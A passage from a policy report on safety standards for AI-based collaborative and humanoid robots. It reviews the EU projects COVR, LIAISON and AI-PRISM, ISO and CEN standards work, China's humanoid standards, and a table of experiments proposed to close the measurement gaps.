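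If a research project started in January 2027 and took these steps one after another, skipping only the publicly available specification, the full standard would appear in about 2036. Overlapping the steps would save time, but hardly enough to finish by August 2028, when the EU's new AI requirements for machinery must apply.

### COVR and its contact tests

COVR began in January 2018, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. Its partners wrote more than 20 test protocols and built a free online toolkit, according to Fraunhofer IFF's *Research and Development in Robotic Systems*.

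In March 2021, CEN called for participants in a workshop based on this work. CEN-CENELEC (2021) then opened the draft to public comment for 60 days. The 17 people who developed and approved the final text included some from an Italian accident insurer and the Swedish Work Environment Authority. The result, CEN's *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022), groups tests by protective behaviour, as the protocols do. The tester checks the complete robot's behaviour, regardless of how the maker achieved it. This suits learned models well because nobody has to explain the model's internal numbers.

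The agreement contains only two worked protocols and a template for writing others. It covers mechanical hazards but not functional safety, so it cannot be used to show whether a stop function reaches performance level d. Users have to define the pass/fail criteria from their own risk assessment.

It also contains no safety requirements. Under CEN's current rules, a workshop "cannot deal with safety aspects", which is awkward for research mainly about safety. SHAREWORK, another EU robot project, accepted the same restriction for its agreement on adapting robots to individual users (CEN-CENELEC, 2022). The rule makes sense because a small group that anyone can join should not decide how much risk workers must accept. But researchers who want to propose a safety limit must therefore go through a technical committee, which is slower.

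From September 2020, a working group of ISO/TC 299, ISO's robotics committee, used COVR's findings on contact forces to write ISO/PAS 5672, a test method published in 2023. The method met an existing need. ISO/TS 15066 had set limits to test against but gave no guidance on testing, as Sirris' *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* explains. In Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions*, the group's leader, Roland Behrens, says that national rules had left many points open and partly contradicted one another.

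Many of the other protocols remain project documents. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded observatory for digital standards, lists one as a project deliverable. The protocol uses a high-speed camera to check whether a robot keeps its distance from an operator, and no assessor has to accept it. The workshop agreement is due for withdrawal by January 2028 unless a committee converts it first.

### LIAISON and the missing feedback

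LIAISON, a smaller project funded through COVR, tried to collect the gaps that robot developers found in standards while using COVR's toolkit and pass them to the people who write the standards. It tested this approach on three standards, for personal care, rehabilitation and agricultural robots.

*D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policymakers* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) reports specific gaps in robot standards. ISO 13482 requires that a robot's wrong decisions cause no "unacceptable risk of harm", but gives no criteria for deciding which risks are unacceptable. The agricultural standard leaves out small autonomous robots. Developers were also unsure whether some robots counted as medical devices. These findings are useful because anyone can check them against the text of the standards.

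The survey results are much weaker. Six of 15 respondents thought that revising standards every five years was too slow. With so few answers, the true share among developers could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Some figures are inconsistent. For example, the brief reports that 28% of 27 respondents saw no link between robot development and policymaking, but no whole number of people out of 27 gives that percentage.

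A representative of the ISO group revising ISO 13482 told LIAISON that cooperation could be valuable, but the brief records no resulting change to a standard. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga later set out the approach in a journal article, *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (2023). One of LIAISON's researchers also helped write COVR's workshop agreement, which may therefore reflect some of LIAISON's experience.

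### AI-PRISM's two agreements

AI-PRISM was an EU project on AI-based robots that work with people in factories. Its researchers developed, among other things, AI-based monitoring to detect and avoid unsafe situations. The plan for their standards workshop, CEN-CENELEC's *Methods for enhancing industrial human-robot collaboration and cooperation* (2025), instead proposes one agreement on human-centred design and another on identifying the skills workers need. Proposers must state on the form whether their work affects safety matters, and if it does, the workshop may not start.

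The design method could still help with strain at work. It combines task analysis, behavioural studies, user workshops and an ethical risk assessment. An installer could use it to find out whether a packer can keep up with the robot all day.

The workshop's schedule was very tight. The plan, dated April 2025, allowed six months in total, and the project that paid for the workshop ended in September. The first meeting also moved from 27 May to 25 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Launch of the CEN Workshop 'Methods for enhancing industrial human-robot collaboration'*. DIN's *Methods for enhancing industrial human-robot collaboration and cooperation* still describes both agreements as proposals, and CORDIS's *AI Powered human-centred Robot Interactions for Smart Manufacturing* does not list either among the project's results. Such lists can be out of date, but there is no sign that either agreement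 has been published. Funders could reduce the risk of unfinished agreements by paying for standards work for a year or two after the research ends.

### What the gap analyses rest on

The broadest recent list of gaps is in a June 2026 white paper from ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore. At a July 2025 workshop, more than 140 industry representatives identified five gaps: data governance and privacy, the safety and reliability of AI, workplace safety, interoperability between systems, and the certification of quality and performance. The paper does not rank the gaps or show how many participants raised each one. Several of its claims about certification cite a 2025 document from NIST, the US standards institute, but the link leads only to NIST's general page on AI risk management.

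Two European analyses are narrower. A StandICT.eu working group (2024) found gaps in standards for automated guided vehicles, communication networks and medical robots, but did not treat learned behaviour as a separate subject. EIC Communities' *Enabling Safe, Trusted, and Autonomous AI in Robotics in Europe* summarises three online sessions with 14 participants from 11 organisations. The participants identified a lack of common safety benchmarks, few ways to test systems that keep learning, and inconsistent terms.

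The Singapore paper and the EIC brief agree that buyers and assessors cannot compare the safety of different robots, and that no accepted way to assess continued learning exists. LIAISON's developers and the EIC participants both complained about unclear definitions. This agreement is some evidence that the problems are real, but people in the same field tend to repeat the same concerns. Continued learning may get too much attention. The EIC brief notes that AI in critical settings is not allowed to learn during use, so evidence for retrained models is needed more urgently.

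euRobotics' *Vienna Statement* (2026), from an association with about 250 member institutions, is openly a position paper. It asks for rules in proportion to risk, places for supervised experiments, and measurable indicators of progress, but it does not measure any gap.

A better gap analysis would be to give the same robot and documents to five notified bodies and compare their decisions. If the bodies agreed about the brakes but not the data, committees would know to start with standards for data.

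### Who is doing the work

ISO/TC 299 is responsible for international robot standards, including the drafts on balancing robots and humanoid datasets. China leads the dataset project. ASTM, an American standards organisation, has a robotics committee, F45, and launched another on AI in manufacturing, F50, in June 2026. F50 is meant to develop test methods for the gaps identified at the Singapore workshop. Early talks between ASTM and Singapore's standards council will probably focus on data. NIST contributes test methods for response robots and voluntary guidance on AI risk.

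Judging by its published calls, the European Union spends far more on building robots than on measuring them. It allocated €174 million to robotics projects for 2023 to 2025 under Horizon Europe, its research programme. A call described in CORDIS's *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation* lets each project spend up to €30 million developing a foundation model. Projects must test their models in simulation and on physical equipment, but they can either build on existing standards or contribute to new ones. The call sets aside no money for comparing results between laboratories. Even 2% of the €30 million, or €600,000, could pay for a useful comparison.

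In its *Apply AI Strategy*, the European Commission also promises centres that assess robots' skills, with a first pilot planned for early 2026 at an EU-funded test facility for manufacturing. A new test method has to be run on the same robot at several sites, and these centres could do that.

China has the most ambitious programme. Its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft, which was open for comment until 23 September, covers capability tests, safety and ethics, among other subjects.

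China has also approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation test platforms, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard is voluntary and is meant to make products easier to compare. Its drafters include the robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi, which know the technology well but also benefit from tests their robots can pass. The number of standards is therefore little evidence of safety until independent laboratories have tried the tests.

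### Writing early or waiting for evidence

An early standard gives everyone the same terms and tests, which can prevent confusion. In 2018, robots from different makers blocked one another in the corridors of Changi General Hospital in Singapore. This led to shared software for coordinating robots, and Singapore now also has a standard for exchanging data between robots, lifts and doors. A committee can simply agree on a data format, because almost any format works if everyone uses it.

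A committee needs measurements to establish how often a detector misses kneeling workers. Numbers written into a standard too early are also hard to remove. ISO kept its 2016 contact limits unchanged in 2025, although later tests suggested that some pressure limits were too high. Some participants in LIAISON's workshop warned that frequent revisions could make standards less dependable and said that single cases should not trigger a revision.

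Waiting also has a drawback, because notified bodies will have to judge learned safety functions from January 2027 whether or not a standard exists. The best course is to standardise terms, test procedures and reporting formats now, and add limits once several laboratories have obtained similar results. Early documents should have an expiry date, as workshop agreements do.

### Experiments that would close the gaps

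The table lists the main missing measurements for robots like the one in the warehouse. A dash means the programmes described above include no specific work item for that measurement. Existing work items often cover only part of the gap.

| Stage | Missing measurement | Work item | Owner | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | How much variety a dataset needs | prEN 18284; ISO 26264-1 for humanoids | CEN and CENELEC; ISO/TC 299 | Train the same detector on equally large datasets from 1, 20 and 100 sites, then test it at new sites |
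| Data | How many labels are wrong | ISO 26264-1 for humanoids | ISO/TC 299 | Have several teams label recordings of people whose positions are known |
| Model | Miss rates under changes in posture, clothing and glare | ISO/IEC 24029-3 (planned); prEN 18229-2 | ISO and IEC; CEN and CENELEC | Stage the same scenes in six laboratories with measured light |
| Model | How often two detectors miss the same person | ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | ISO and IEC | Run detectors from different makers on the same approaches and count shared misses |
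| Complete robot | How well simulation predicts real failures | Chinese standard on simulation platforms | China's market regulator | Run 1,000 paired scenarios at several sites and count cases where only the real robot fails |
| Complete robot | How often and how far walking robots fall when stopped | ISO 25785-1 (draft) | ISO/TC 299 | Stop several designs hundreds of times in different postures and on different floors |
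| Complete robot | Pain and injury limits for a wider range of people | – | ISO/TC 299 maintains the present limits | Repeat the pressure tests with identical equipment in several countries, including older adults |
| Complete robot | Strain from working beside a robot all day | AI-PRISM's proposed agreement on design | CEN workshop | Compare fatigue and errors over full shifts with predictable and varying arm movements |
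| Deployment | How many failures a runtime monitor misses | ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | ISO and IEC | Give different monitors the same recorded failures from unfamiliar sites |
| Deployment | How much old evidence still holds after retraining | – | ASTM F50 is a possible home | Predict the misses of ten successive updates, then count them while a laser scanner does the stopping |
| Deployment | Injuries and near misses per operating hour | – | None yet | Have several fleets report hours, model versions and incidents in one format for a year |

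The test of shared misses would be among the cheapest, because laboratories could reuse one set of recordings without moving a robot. Reporting incidents per hour needs no new technology, but makers would have to reveal figures that could embarrass them. They are unlikely to do so unless their competitors must too, so authorities would probably have to require it.
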